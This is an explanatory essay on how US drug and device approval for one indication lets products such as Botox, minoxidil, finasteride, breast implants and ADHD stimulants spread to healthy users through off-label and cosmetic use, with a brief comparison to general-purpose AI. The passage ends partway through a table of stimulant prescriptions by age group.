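# Medical approval for one use as a route to general enhancement, and what it teaches about AI

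## What a medical approval covers and why other uses stay legal

In most countries, a company needs permission from a public authority to sell a new medicine, and many medical devices need it too. The permission is for a stated purpose, called the product's indication, which specifies the condition, the patients and the dose. Once the product is on sale, doctors can usually prescribe it for other purposes, which is called off-label use. Some of those purposes have nothing to do with illness. Students take Ritalin, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), to study longer, and healthy people take modafinil, which regulators approved for narcolepsy and other sleep disorders, to stay alert.

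Enhancement, or non-therapeutic use, means using a medical product to improve the abilities or looks of a healthy person. Much off-label use is ordinary treatment of sick people, but it overlaps with enhancement often enough that approval for a single disease can become the way a product reaches the general public. Governments now face a similar difficulty with artificial intelligence, where a developer may name one purpose for a system that can serve many.

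In the United States the authority is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which works under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938.

### The maker chooses the question

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends the FDA its trial results and what the U.S. Code calls "specimens of the labeling proposed to be used". Labelling is the printed matter that accompanies the product, chiefly the detailed leaflet for prescribers, and it contains the proposed indication. The rest of the assessment depends on that indication. As of June 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Refusal to approve an NDA* (new drug application) lists twenty grounds for turning a drug down. To avoid refusal on the safety and effectiveness grounds, a drug must be safe and must work under the conditions "prescribed, recommended, or suggested in its proposed labeling".

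No drug is perfectly safe, so "safe and effective" has come to mean that the benefits of the proposed use outweigh its health risks. A company typically shows this with one or two clinical trials. The result can differ between uses of the same drug. In *Non-Therapeutic Uses and the FDA* (2018), the law professor Patricia Zettler gives the example of Avastin, which the FDA had approved for cancers of the breast, colon, lung, kidney and brain. In 2011 the agency decided that nobody had shown Avastin to be safe and effective for metastatic breast cancer and withdrew its approval for that use, but the drug stayed on the market for the others.

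The FDA therefore judges a drug for the use its maker proposes. If a company proposes a drug for narcolepsy, the FDA compares benefit and risk in people with narcolepsy. It does not assess whether the same tablet helps a rested student before an exam, or harms one who takes it for ten years. The FDA can refuse a drug if its labelling is misleading or its maker has left out information relevant to the evaluation, but neither ground obliges a company to test a use it has not proposed. This leads to the situation Zettler describes, in which the FDA has not evaluated the performance-enhancing uses for which students know Ritalin, modafinil and Adderall (another ADHD drug).

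Devices go through more varied procedures. Pacemakers and implanted brain stimulators typically need full approval, while makers of many other devices only have to show that theirs is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. These decisions also apply to an intended use, meaning the purpose for which the maker or seller offers the product. The FDA infers that purpose mostly from the company's public claims, though other evidence can count. Intended use determines both whether a product counts as a drug or device and which use the agency reviews.

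### Definitions that already reach enhancement

Congress wrote the Act broadly enough to give a health agency some say over products for people who are well. The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* defines a drug as an article intended for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, or an article other than food intended to "affect the structure or any function of the body". The definition of a device repeats that phrase. A device differs from a drug in that it does not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in or on the body, or through being metabolised.

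The second half of each definition doesn't mention illness, so a pill sold to sharpen memory fits, as does a brain stimulator sold for athletic stamina. Read literally, it covers much more. In a Supreme Court case about tobacco, Justice Stephen Breyer remarked that the device definition could include thermal pyjamas. Courts and the FDA have narrowed it in some cases. In cases about wrinkle creams in the 1960s and 1970s, judges called a cream a drug only if its claims sounded medical or "drug-type", although a promise to tighten the skin could be enough. The FDA has declined to treat recreational exercise machines as devices. Cosmetics, dietary supplements and tobacco have their own definitions and rules.

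The boundary moved the other way for contact lenses. In 2003 the FDA considered purely decorative lenses, such as cat-eye lenses for Halloween, to be cosmetics as long as sellers made no claims about the body. These lenses carry the same risk of infection and blindness as corrective lenses, and in 2005 Congress classified all contact lenses as medical devices, whatever their purpose.

A company may openly apply for approval of an enhancement, and companies have won approval this way for products that alter appearance. The FDA may not consider whether society would be better off without such a product. None of the twenty grounds for refusal concerns fairness, social pressure or morals. Zettler reads the statutes the same way, and quotes the FDA's own statement, made about animal cloning, that it was not charged with addressing "moral, religious, or ethical issues". But Zettler grants that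 health concerns and moral ones can be hard to tell apart, and that regulators, including the FDA, have at times mixed them.

Critics disagree about whether this is a defect. Fox (2008), in *The Regulation of Biotechnologies*, argues that anyone worried about competitive fairness must restate the worry as one about safety or efficacy, and that subtle coercion has to be judged by cost-benefit analysis. In Fox's view this "stacks the deck" in favour of any safe enhancer, when the better question would be, "Is this a good use of medical technology?" Fox seems right about the law. If a drug is safe and does what its maker promises, the FDA cannot refuse it because other people will then feel obliged to take it. It is less clear whether the agency should have that power. *Biomedical Enhancements*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, takes the opposite view to Fox, arguing that a ban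 on enhancement would turn some people's dislikes into law and give up real benefits, such as drivers who stay awake and surgeons with steadier hands.

### Why doctors may prescribe for other uses

Off-label prescribing of drugs is legal partly because the Act's new-drug provisions stop applying once a drug has been shipped. The FDA set out this reading in August 1972 in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (1972), because widespread prescribing for unlisted conditions had raised questions about doctors' legal responsibilities. The agency reasoned that the new-drug provisions apply when a drug ships across state lines. A court had held in the 1940s that the Act didn't cover violations after shipment. In response, Congress extended the rules on adulterated and misbranded goods to that period in 1948, but it didn't change the new-drug rules. A company therefore meets its obligations if the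 drug ships with the approved leaflet and neither sender nor recipient intends an unapproved use. Once the drug is in a local pharmacy, a physician may change the dose or prescribe it for a different condition without telling the FDA.

The agency's other reason was congressional intent. In the debates over the 1938 Act and the 1962 amendments, which added proof of effectiveness to proof of safety, the FDA found repeated statements that it was not to interfere with medical practice. States traditionally regulate doctors, and a patient harmed by a careless prescription can sue for malpractice. But where an unapproved use became widespread or endangered public health, the FDA considered itself "obligated" to investigate and to take whatever action was warranted, from requiring a new warning to withdrawing the drug.

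For devices, Congress wrote this principle into law in 1997. Under the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), nothing in the Act limits a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device "for any condition or disease" within a legitimate relationship with a patient. The FDA can still restrict a device's sale and labelling, and the existing ban on promoting unapproved uses remains. Congress did not say whether wanting smoother skin or a quicker mind counts as a "condition". Doctors' freedom has exceptions for both drugs and devices. Growth hormone, for example, has its own statutory restriction.

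*The Case for Legal Regulation of Physicians' Off-Label Prescribing* (Rosoff and Coleman, 2011) describes how nobody supervises off-label prescribing. The federal government leaves the regulation of medicine to the states, the states mostly defer to the profession, and the profession recommends evidence-based prescribing without requiring it. Decision-makers at each level often believe that someone else is supervising it. The federal rules that protect research subjects do not cover it either. They apply to a "systematic investigation" meant to produce generalisable knowledge, and the law considers a doctor who tries an untested use on one patient to be treating that patient.

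Still, there are good reasons to let doctors prescribe off-label. Companies often run their trials in adults, but children get the same diseases. Rosoff and Coleman give the example of daunorubicin, which the FDA approved for certain leukaemias in adults and which is also a mainstay of treatment for the analogous disease in children. Off-label prescribing is especially common in cancer care, where doctors may have good trial evidence for a use long before the label changes, if it ever does. When only a few hundred people have a disease, a company has little to gain financially from running the trials a new indication requires, and a strict rule against off-label use could leave those patients with no lawful drug. The FDA observed in 1972 that careful reports of unapproved use can lead to the acceptance of previously unknown uses.

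A drug prescribed for an untested use may harm patients, or it may fail while they go without a treatment that works. Most patients do not know they are taking this risk. In a 2004 poll that Rosoff and Coleman cite, 51 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that doctors could prescribe a drug only for the diseases it was approved to treat; 31 per cent did not. Many doctors do not know a drug's approved uses either. Off-label prescribing also means spending money on treatments with little evidence behind them, and off-label uses make up as much as a fifth of all drug use in the United States. Rosoff and Coleman would place binding legal limits on off-label uses, except those supported by high-quality evidence.

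The best arguments for off-label freedom apply less well to enhancement, because they concern people who are ill and have no approved option. A healthy person who wants an edge at work has no disease whose relief could offset a side effect. Yet the legal rule generally treats the two alike. One can also argue, as Zettler does in part, that the FDA could reasonably regard the buyer of an enhancement as needing less protection than a patient, because the buyer chooses freely while illness may force the patient to accept a risky drug. That argument is weaker for a stimulant that half the class is taking than for a wrinkle treatment, because the other students may feel pressure to take the stimulant too.

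The European Union splits the work similarly. The European Commission, advised by the European Medicines Agency, authorises many new medicines for listed therapeutic indications, and national agencies authorise others. Member states regulate medical practice, and their rules on paying for off-label treatment differ. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that EU law does not forbid off-label prescribing, in a case about Italian doctors who were using Avastin for an eye disease. The European position on enhancement is less settled than the American one. The EU definition of a medicine also covers substances that modify bodily functions, but in 2014 the same court excluded some that do so without any benefit to health. That case concerned synthetic cannabis, and it leaves open whether a drug counts as a medicine if its only effect is to make healthy people perform better.

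### Where treatment ends

A legislator who wanted to keep off-label use legal for the sick but not for the healthy would need to distinguish therapy from enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives a working definition of enhancements as biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health. Some cases are easy to classify. Growth hormone is treatment for a patient with a diagnosed deficiency, but enhancement for someone whose levels are normal.

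Vaccination is harder to classify as treatment or enhancement. It strengthens the immune system of a person who is not ill, sometimes beyond anything the body would manage unaided, yet almost everyone regards it as a proper part of medicine. If treatment means bringing people back to normal functioning, vaccines count as enhancement. Defining treatment as whatever addresses a disease, including a future one, would cover vaccines, but that definition depends on what counts as a disease, which changes over time. Medicine has also never been limited to cures. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* mentions contraception, plastic surgery and cosmetic dentistry among standard medical practices.

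Even a single prescription can be hard to classify. Zettler imagines a woman with occasional, mild social anxiety who sometimes takes a tranquilliser because it makes her feel good. She might be treating herself, enhancing herself or taking a recreational drug. The FDA has no formal definition to settle which, and has not needed one for its purposes, because a product's status as a drug doesn't depend on whether anyone is ill.

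Whether an intervention is an enhancement depends on how someone uses it. Surgery that strengthens an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are no "enhancement technologies" per se. The developer of almost any enhancement can therefore find a therapeutic use to justify testing and selling it.

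### From a narrow approval to a broad use

Enhancers therefore tend to reach healthy people indirectly. A company finds a disease that its product can treat, wins approval for that use, and starts selling the product. Someone then notices that it has a desirable effect in people without the disease. Healthy people start asking for it, and their doctors prescribe it, which doesn't require the FDA's permission. The company may then pay for trials of the new use and apply for a wider label, which would let it advertise that use. If it doesn't, a market grows around a use that is widely known but that no regulator has reviewed.

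Minoxidil gained a separate approval for its second use. It was a tablet for high blood pressure, but subjects in its clinical trials began to grow hair, which shows that a second use can be discovered before the first is approved. The manufacturer, Upjohn, developed a version to put on the scalp and spent three years on trials of it. The FDA approved this version as Rogaine, for men in 1988 and for women in 1991, and people have been able to buy it without a prescription since 1996. ADHD stimulants have no such approval for study, though students widely use them for it. Modafinil falls between these cases. One of its approved uses is for sleepiness in "shift work disorder", which some critics regard as an ordinary consequence of working at night, better addressed with humane schedules than with a drug.

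In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg write that the licensing system developed around medicine that prevents, diagnoses, cures or alleviates disease, and has "no room for enhancing medicine". Every drug then on the market with some potential to improve cognition had begun as a treatment for a specific disorder, such as ADHD, narcolepsy or Alzheimer's disease, and its effect on healthy people was a lucky accident. Bostrom and Sandberg argue that companies might make faster progress if they could work on such drugs directly, without first showing that the drugs treat a recognised disease.

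"No room" overstates how restrictive American law is, as Rogaine shows. The claim fits drugs for the mind much better than products for appearance, partly for reasons outside the statutes. The FDA will accept people's own judgement of the result as evidence for cosmetic products. But Zettler notes that studies of cognitive enhancers tend to measure scores on narrow tests while buyers hope for broader benefits, which makes a successful trial harder to define. Health insurers also generally pay for what is medically necessary and not for enhancement, so a company has good reason to seek approval for treating a disease even where the law doesn't require a disease.

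Bostrom and Sandberg see two harmful side effects. The first is medicalisation, the redefinition of an ordinary trait as a condition for medicine to treat. If many people would benefit from better concentration, they need an ADHD diagnosis before they can get the drug. This is an illustration, and Bostrom and Sandberg do not measure how many diagnoses arise this way. The second side effect is unequal access. A healthy person who wants an enhancer needs to find an open-minded doctor, which is easier for people with good information and connections.

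Bostrom and Sandberg's remedies would change the question a regulator asks. One is to permit any enhancement, with suitable warnings, if it is no riskier than activities society already allows, such as mountain climbing or smoking. Another is a personal licence for people who can show that they understand an enhancement's risks and can handle them responsibly. They acknowledge that if the test for a licence were too demanding, people with low cognitive capacity, who may have the most to gain, could find it hard to pass.

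## Judging before approval how far use will spread: the cosmetic drugs

When a company applies to sell a drug for one disease, the regulator could also estimate how many people without the disease will use it. For some products that change a person's looks, that number has reached the millions. The FDA has reviewed several of these products explicitly for cosmetic use, so there is a record of how it weighs a serious risk against a cosmetic benefit such as a smoother forehead.

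### Botulinum toxin

Botulinum toxin is the poison that causes botulism, a paralysing and sometimes fatal illness. A tiny dose injected into a muscle blocks the nerve signals that make the muscle contract. The American ophthalmologist Alan Scott developed the toxin as a treatment for crossed eyes, and in December 1989 the FDA approved it for that disorder and for blepharospasm, in which the eyelids clamp shut involuntarily. The drug company Allergan soon acquired the product and sold it as Botox, which was then a specialist's drug with few patients.

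In 1987 Jean Carruthers, an ophthalmologist in Vancouver, was using the toxin to treat a woman for eyelid spasms. The woman asked for injections between her eyebrows as well, because they gave her an untroubled expression. Carruthers and her husband Alastair, a dermatologist, began treating frown lines deliberately and published their results in 1992. Through the rest of the decade, dermatologists and plastic surgeons injected the toxin off-label for wrinkles. In hindsight this use was predictable, because muscle contractions cause wrinkles and the toxin stops the contractions. Zettler calls the cosmetic use "fairly intuitive".

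Allergan then ran two randomised, placebo-controlled trials, which together enrolled 537 people with moderate to severe frown lines. Subjects and researchers both rated the lines after 30 days, without knowing who had received the toxin. Roughly 80 per cent of the people given toxin had no lines or only mild ones, against 3 per cent of those given placebo. In 2002 the FDA approved the drug, under the name Botox Cosmetic, for "the temporary improvement in the appearance" of frown lines between the eyebrows. By then doctors had been using it on frown lines for about ten years.

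The FDA knew the drug carried serious risks. The 2002 label warned of rare, sometimes fatal heart problems and of the possible transmission of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. It later emerged that the toxin can travel from the injection site and cause symptoms of botulism, including difficulty breathing. The label now has a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest kind, about this risk. The agency still kept the cosmetic approval and extended it to crow's feet in 2013 and forehead lines in 2017, on evidence similar to that for frown lines.

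By 2006 Botox was earning more than $1 billion a year, about half of it from cosmetic use. The American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *2024 Minimally Invasive Procedures* estimates that 9,883,711 injections of Botox and competing botulinum toxins were given in the United States in 2024, up from 9,480,949 the year before. These figures count treatments, and because the effect wears off within months, one person may have several a year. They are also less exact than they look, because the society sent its questionnaire to more than 5,000 surgeons and received almost 1,000 replies. The International Society of Aesthetic Plastic Surgery (ISAPS) estimated only 7.8 million treatments worldwide in 2024, but it counted only those given by plastic surgeons. For 2025 the American society's *Annual Plastic Surgery Statistics* give no number of injections, because the society is looking for a better source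 of data, but they show that these injections made up half of all minimally invasive cosmetic treatments.

### Hair-loss drugs

The makers of minoxidil and finasteride each developed a separate product for hair. Upjohn had good reason to do so with minoxidil, because the blood-pressure tablet could cause serious heart problems and the drug could make hair grow without circulating through the whole body. In trials of the scalp version, 26 per cent of men reported moderate to dense regrowth after four months, against 11 per cent on placebo. Among women, 19 per cent reported moderate regrowth after eight months, against 7 per cent on placebo. So about one man in seven and one woman in eight had this much regrowth because of the drug. The most common side effect was an irritated scalp, and the FDA accepted a small benefit because the risks were mild.

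Merck was already selling finasteride for enlarged prostates when it applied to sell a tablet with a fifth of the dose, called Propecia, for hair loss in men. The FDA approved it in 1997. Merck had run three randomised trials that measured success by the men's own assessments and by hair counts. After a year, 65 per cent of the men on Propecia had increased growth, against 37 per cent on placebo. The drug works better than minoxidil but is riskier. It can harm a male fetus if a pregnant woman takes it, and it alters the results of the blood test used to screen for prostate cancer. In 2011 a warning about an increased risk of high-grade prostate cancer was added to the label. The FDA dealt with these risks by approving the drug only for men and requiring warnings, and by 2018 it had not moved to withdraw the approval.

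Either company could have left hair loss to off-label prescribing. Zettler suggests they applied for approval because they wanted to advertise. Upjohn ran one of the industry's first campaigns aimed directly at consumers, asking whether a bald spot could hurt a man's chances of getting a job or a date. Propecia became one of the most heavily advertised prescription drugs in the country and reached sales of roughly $400 million a year.

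The separate products also let the FDA examine the drug in the form and at the dose that healthy people would take. Eye doctors' vials of botulinum toxin worked equally well on foreheads, so cosmetic use could grow for years before anyone submitted a trial of it. A man who wanted to regrow hair with the original minoxidil had to swallow a tablet that could damage his heart. Before the first approval, an authority can ask whether the product as sold would already suit a healthy user. But it can't count on the maker to submit a second application. Dutasteride, a prostate drug related to finasteride, also seems to regrow men's hair, but as of 2018 the FDA had not approved it for that use.

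### Breast implants and fillers

The FDA has accepted greater risks for the sake of appearance with devices than with hair-loss drugs. Companies had been selling breast implants since the early 1960s, but Congress created the modern system of device regulation only in 1976, and the FDA did not require applications for approval of implants until 1991. In 2000 it approved its first implants, which were filled with salt water, for reconstruction and for purely cosmetic enlargement. The agency thought a recipient would likely need further surgery during her life, but it judged that the benefits of both uses outweighed the risks, provided that the makers met certain conditions, including a ten-year follow-up study.

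The agency did treat the two uses somewhat differently. It limited cosmetic use, but not reconstruction, to adults. Until 2006 it allowed silicone implants, which people then thought more dangerous than salt-water ones, only for reconstruction. The fear that silicone caused autoimmune disease turned out to be unfounded, but in 2019 Allergan recalled its textured implants at the FDA's request because of their link to a rare cancer of the immune system. In 2021 the agency restricted sales of all breast implants to providers who review a checklist of risks with each patient.

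Cosmetic use is now much more common than reconstructive use. The American Society of Plastic Surgeons counted 304,234 cosmetic implant operations in the United States in 2025, including revisions. In the same statistics, reconstructive operations that put in a permanent implant add up to about 72,500.

Dermal fillers are gels that a doctor injects to smooth wrinkles or plump the lips. They count as devices because they physically fill the skin. The FDA has approved dozens since the early 1980s, at least some of them based on trials in which researchers and subjects judged whether the wrinkles looked better. Bruising and pain are common. Rarer effects include the death of skin tissue, anaphylactic shock and permanent hard lumps. Fox News, citing the plastic surgeons' figures, reported 5,331,426 treatments in 2024 with hyaluronic acid, the most popular type.

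### What predicted spread

The products that spread have several features in common, and an authority could look for most of them before approving a product. The basic one is that the product has an effect on a healthy body that people want. Many drugs, such as antibiotics, offer nothing to a healthy person, but botulinum toxin relaxes a healthy muscle as readily as a diseased one. An authority can often tell this from the mechanism alone, and sometimes from the company's own trials, as when Upjohn's patients grew hair.

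The risk must also be tolerable at the dose a healthy person would take. A standard cosmetic treatment for frown lines uses 20 units of Botox, while treatment for some muscle disorders uses 200 or more. An authority that looks only at the safety record in patients could therefore overestimate the danger to cosmetic users and underestimate how many of them there will be.

Lack of insurance cover has often helped cosmetic products spread, because when customers pay cash, no insurer asks whether the treatment is necessary. Cash payment also gives doctors a reason to offer the treatment. Dermatologists and plastic surgeons already had patients who came to them about their looks, and the law let them prescribe cosmetic drugs for those patients, which it does not do for growth hormone. A drug that only hospital cancer specialists prescribed would spread more slowly.

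The last feature is a result the buyer can see. Economists distinguish experience goods, whose quality buyers learn through use, from credence goods, whose quality they must take on trust. Drugs are usually credence goods, since a patient can't easily tell whether a tablet prevented a heart attack. A wrinkle treatment is closer to an experience good. Satisfied customers come back when the effect wears off, and other people can see the result too.

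These features come from a handful of products, most of them chosen because they succeeded. At least one product, Kybella, had nearly all of the features and disappointed. Kybella is an injection that dissolves fat under the chin. The FDA approved it in 2015 for that cosmetic purpose alone, after trials in which 70 per cent of those treated had less fat, against about 19 per cent on placebo. The benefit was visible, customers paid cash, and Allergan, which already supplied cosmetic doctors with Botox, soon became the seller. Yet Allergan cut its forecast of peak yearly sales from $400 million to $100 million. Minoxidil had a much smaller advantage over placebo in its trials, but its estimated worldwide revenue in 2015 was $1.2 billion. The trials measured different things, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a strong trial result is a poor guide to the number of users. The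 features are more useful for identifying products that could spread than for predicting how far they will. Weight-loss drugs also have most of these features.

### Counting the people outside the indication

An invented example shows why the number of outside users matters. Suppose a new drug has two groups of users: 100,000 patients with the disease, and 2,000,000 people who take it for some other reason. Each patient gains 0.02 years of healthy life on average, about a week. Each outside user loses 0.002 years, about 18 hours. The effect on everyone is the sum of two terms:

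- patients: 100,000 × 0.02 = +2,000 healthy years
- outside users: 2,000,000 × (−0.002) = −4,000 healthy years

The total is −2,000, so the drug does more harm than good even though it helps the people it was meant for. If outside users instead gain 0.001 years each (about nine hours), the second term becomes +2,000 and the total +4,000. An ordinary approval tests only the first term, which is +2,000 in both cases.

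In the harmful version, the drug's benefits and harms are equal at 1,000,000 outside users. An authority would approve it if it expected 500,000 outside users, but not if it expected 2,000,000. The forecast of how far use will spread therefore matters as much as the estimate of harm, but usually nobody makes that forecast.

The harm is also hard to detect. An average loss of 0.002 years could mean that one user in 20,000 dies 40 years early and the rest are unharmed. A trial the size of Allergan's, with 537 people, would almost certainly include no such death. To detect the risk, an authority would have to follow users after approval or infer it from what it knows about the drug in patients.

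Measuring benefit in healthy years also leaves out the reason people buy a cosmetic drug. By that measure, a man who regrows his hair gains nothing, and any side effect counts as a net loss. The second term can be positive for such a drug only if the authority puts a value on looking better, which is a large part of the argument over whether to approve enhancements at all.

### Whether the FDA may count them

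For most drugs the FDA counts only the first term. But its 2023 guidance for companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products*, says that "in certain circumstances" the agency also considers people outside the intended patient population. It gives two examples. For a drug or vaccine for a communicable disease, the FDA considers transmission. For controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioids and stimulants that the law restricts because people misuse them, it considers misuse and accidental exposure among anyone who may have access to the drug. Congress recognised in the SUPPORT Act, a 2018 law on the opioid crisis, that the agency may do this for controlled substances in decisions about both drugs and devices.

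In 2017 the FDA asked the maker of the opioid painkiller Opana ER to stop selling it because people were injecting it, although it still relieved pain in patients who took it as directed. In *FDA proposes using a public-health lens when considering new product approvals*, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, argues that the same public-health approach could cover antibiotics, whose overuse breeds resistant bacteria, and vaccines, which also affect people who don't receive them.

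*Implementing a Public Health Perspective in FDA Drug Regulation* (Zettler, Riley and Kesselheim, 2018) argues that the FDA should consider how people really use a drug when it decides on approval or withdrawal, at least where the drug affects people other than the patient, and that the existing Act already allows this. The paper is mainly about opioids, but its legal argument is broader. If that argument is right, the agency needs no new law to consider how many healthy people will take a drug. It is less clear that the argument covers cosmetic use. Botulinum toxin is not a controlled substance, and one person's injection doesn't infect anyone else. The FDA would still need a reason to treat a cosmetic user, who chose the drug, like someone harmed by another person's prescription.

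The agency has been reluctant to go this far. According to *Beyond Individual Patients*, a Pink Sheet trade press article on the FDA's draft advice, looking beyond the patients on the label was not new policy, but the agency seemed to have done it "only grudgingly" before. It may become less reluctant if companies gain more freedom to advertise unapproved uses. Zettler (2017), in *The Indirect Consequences of Expanded Off-Label Promotion*, argues that legal protection for such advertising could affect FDA decisions beyond advertising. More advertising would presumably lead more people to take a drug for unapproved uses, giving the agency more reason to weigh the risks to them when it decides on the original use.

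In its advice on controlled substances, the FDA mentions the harm that a drug may do to people outside the indication, but not the good. An agency that counted this way would detect the harm from the harmful version of the invented drug, but would ignore the 2,000 healthy years that outside users gain from the beneficial version. One argument for this caution is that a company could otherwise use a speculative benefit to healthy people to win approval for a drug that barely helps patients. A company that wants the benefits of a second use counted can run trials of that use and apply for approval.

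### Approving an enhancement openly

When the FDA approves the second use, the people it covers move from the second term of the calculation to the first. After 2002, adults with frown lines were part of the intended population for botulinum toxin, and the FDA had trial results for them.

The main argument for open approval is that it produces this evidence. Companies rarely pay for large trials without something in return, and approval gives them the right to advertise. *Biomedical Enhancements*, in Issues in Science and Technology, therefore supports keeping the limits on off-label advertising, so that companies have a reason to seek approval for enhancement. Allergan challenged those limits in court but dropped the case as part of a settlement. A 2016 law may also encourage companies to apply, since it lets the FDA consider data from ordinary medical practice when it reviews a new use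 of an approved drug. That could make an application cheaper if doctors already prescribe the drug for enhancement.

Open approval also makes labels more honest. The Botox Cosmetic label names the lines the drug treats and says that the improvement is temporary, and nobody has to invent a disease to get it. A buyer of an off-label enhancement gets a leaflet written for patients with some other condition. But the trials behind Botox Cosmetic's 2002 approval measured the result after 30 days, while many customers repeat the injections for years. The FDA also could not legally consider whether Botox was worth its price compared with a cheaper cream.

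Opponents argue that approval medicalises ordinary traits, and the history gives them some support. The FDA's approval letter for Botox Cosmetic described the use as "treatment" of frown lines, and the label grades the lines as moderate to severe, as if they were symptoms. Upjohn presented baldness in its advertisements as a threat to a man's career and told men to see a doctor. But approving drugs only for diseases also medicalises traits, as Bostrom and Sandberg pointed out. Openly approving cosmetic uses avoids false diagnoses but allows this kind of advertising, and it is hard to say whether the diagnoses or the advertising would do more to change how people think about wrinkles.

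Advertising also adds to social pressure. As more people smooth their foreheads, untreated faces look older by comparison. The pressure could be stronger for drugs that improve performance. *Biomedical Enhancements* describes an employer that requires its night staff to take modafinil, and notes that American labour law doesn't clearly forbid this if the drug is relatively safe. Zettler thinks such pressure almost certainly doesn't compare with a seriously ill patient's situation, but a worker who must take the drug to keep a job still isn't choosing freely.

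Another objection is that nobody can weigh a benefit whose value is a matter of taste. The law professor Maxwell Mehlman, whom Zettler quotes, asks how the government could decide that the complications of a liposuction device outweigh what a better figure is worth to the patient. If it can't, it can't refuse any cosmetic product that works. Zettler answers with the example of skin-bleaching drugs, which the FDA declined in 1990 to recognise as safe and effective without individual approval. But the agency declined because it lacked data, and it didn't find that the benefit was too small for the risk, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Silicone breast implants are a better example. For years the FDA allowed them for reconstruction but not for enlargement, apparently because it thought only reconstruction justified the risk.

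Silicone implants, however, are an exception. After reviewing the hair-loss drugs, Botox, Kybella, implants, fillers and decorative contact lenses, Zettler concludes that the FDA has not treated aesthetic uses very differently from therapeutic ones. It has accepted small benefits, as with minoxidil, and potentially fatal risks, as with Botox and fillers, and it has generally not used its strictest safety programmes for these products. This is somewhat at odds with the agency's 2023 advice that it is likely to tolerate less risk from preventive medicines because the people who take them may be healthy, as people who buy wrinkle treatments usually are.

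Zettler thinks the FDA's approach can be defended. A regulator can err by approving a bad product or by refusing a good one. People die when it refuses a good cancer drug, but not when it refuses a good wrinkle treatment, which suggests being stricter with cosmetics. The reasons for leniency are that cosmetic customers choose freely and can see whether the product works, and that an agency may prefer to save its political strength for disputes over important medicines. Customers' ability to see the result is the best of these reasons, but it doesn't help them detect a risk of one in 20,000.

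That reason is even weaker for drugs meant to improve the mind, since a student can't easily tell whether a tablet made an essay better. The FDA has approved few such drugs. One exception is caffeine, which it recognised in 1988 as a safe and effective non-prescription drug for restoring alertness in tired adults, at about the dose in a cup of coffee. Zettler therefore limits the finding to aesthetic uses and accepts that the agency might judge performance-enhancing drugs differently.

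## Relying on a diagnosis to limit use: prescription stimulants

The United States tries to keep stimulants such as Adderall and Ritalin from healthy people by requiring a prescription, which a prescriber is supposed to write only for a medical reason, usually ADHD. This restriction works only as well as diagnosis can distinguish people who have ADHD from people who would like to concentrate better.

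### How the gate works and how people get past it

Adderall is a mixture of amphetamine salts, and Ritalin contains methylphenidate, a different stimulant with similar effects. Federal law places both in Schedule II, the strictest category for drugs with an accepted medical use. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets yearly production quotas for these drugs and registers everyone who prescribes them. Patients need a new prescription for every fill. The FDA has not required a REMS for either drug, the kind of safety programme that can limit who may prescribe or receive it.

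No blood test or brain scan can confirm ADHD. A clinician asks about symptoms such as losing things, fidgeting and leaving tasks unfinished, which most people have now and then. Under the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, an adult needs at least five symptoms from one of two lists of nine to be diagnosed. Several of them must go back to childhood and appear in more than one setting, such as work and home. They must also interfere with the person's life, and there must be no other disorder that explains them better. Much of the evidence is the patient's own account.

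Use can spread despite the diagnosis requirement in three ways. The first is a wider definition of the disorder. In 2013 the diagnostic manual raised the age by which symptoms must have appeared from 7 to 12, and for people aged 17 and over it lowered the number of symptoms required from six to five. A person who meets the wider criteria has ADHD, so treating them with a drug approved for adult ADHD is approved use. The group of eligible patients can therefore grow without any decision by the FDA.

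When a diagnosis is lenient or mistaken, the prescription looks like approved use on paper. But the patient doesn't have the condition on the label, so the use is off-label, perhaps without the prescriber or the patient knowing. A prescriber who does know is in more legal trouble than with most drugs, because stimulants are controlled drugs and a prescription for one must serve a legitimate medical purpose. Doctors can still prescribe stimulants off-label for other illnesses, such as depression.

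The third way is for a patient to give or sell pills to someone else. This is illegal, and it isn't off-label prescribing, because no clinician has made a decision about the person who takes the pills.

### From pep pills to adult ADHD

American companies sold amphetamine from the 1930s, first in inhalers for blocked noses and then as tablets. Armies gave it to soldiers in the Second World War, and doctors later prescribed it for low mood and weight loss. *America's First Amphetamine Epidemic 1929–1971* (Rasmussen, 2008) cites an FDA estimate that by 1962 manufacturers were producing about eight billion 10-milligram tablets a year, or some 43 for every American. Many users became dependent. Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act in 1970, and in 1971 the government moved amphetamine and methylphenidate into Schedule II. Most of the older uses disappeared from the labels.

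By then the typical patient was a child. The FDA had approved stimulants for children's behavioural problems from 1961, and for decades companies won approval for new versions by studying them in children. From 2004 the agency also approved some brands, including Adderall XR and Concerta, for adults with ADHD. Adult use was already growing. The share of medical visits at which doctors prescribed a stimulant rose from 0.11 per cent in 1994–1997 to 0.70 per cent in 2006–2009, according to research cited in *Demographic and Genetic Predictors of ADHD Diagnoses and Medications*.

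### Who receives the prescriptions

The most detailed national figures come from *Stimulant Prescription Trends in the United States from 2012* (2024), which the health-data company IQVIA prepared for the DEA. Pharmacies dispensed 50.4 million stimulant prescriptions in 2012 and 80.8 million in 2023. The number of patients grew from 11.1 million to 16.5 million.

| Patients | 2012 (millions of prescriptions) | 2019 | 2023 | Change, 2019–2023 |
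|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–10 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 7.9 | −9% |
| Aged 11–20 | 17.7 | 18.5 | 17.7 | −4% |
| Aged 21–30 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 13.4 | +17% |
| Aged 31–40 | 5.4 | 12.1 | 18.4 | +52% |
| Aged 41–50 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 12.1 | +49% |
| Aged 51–60 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 6.9 | +30% |
| Aged 61 and over | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 | +33% |
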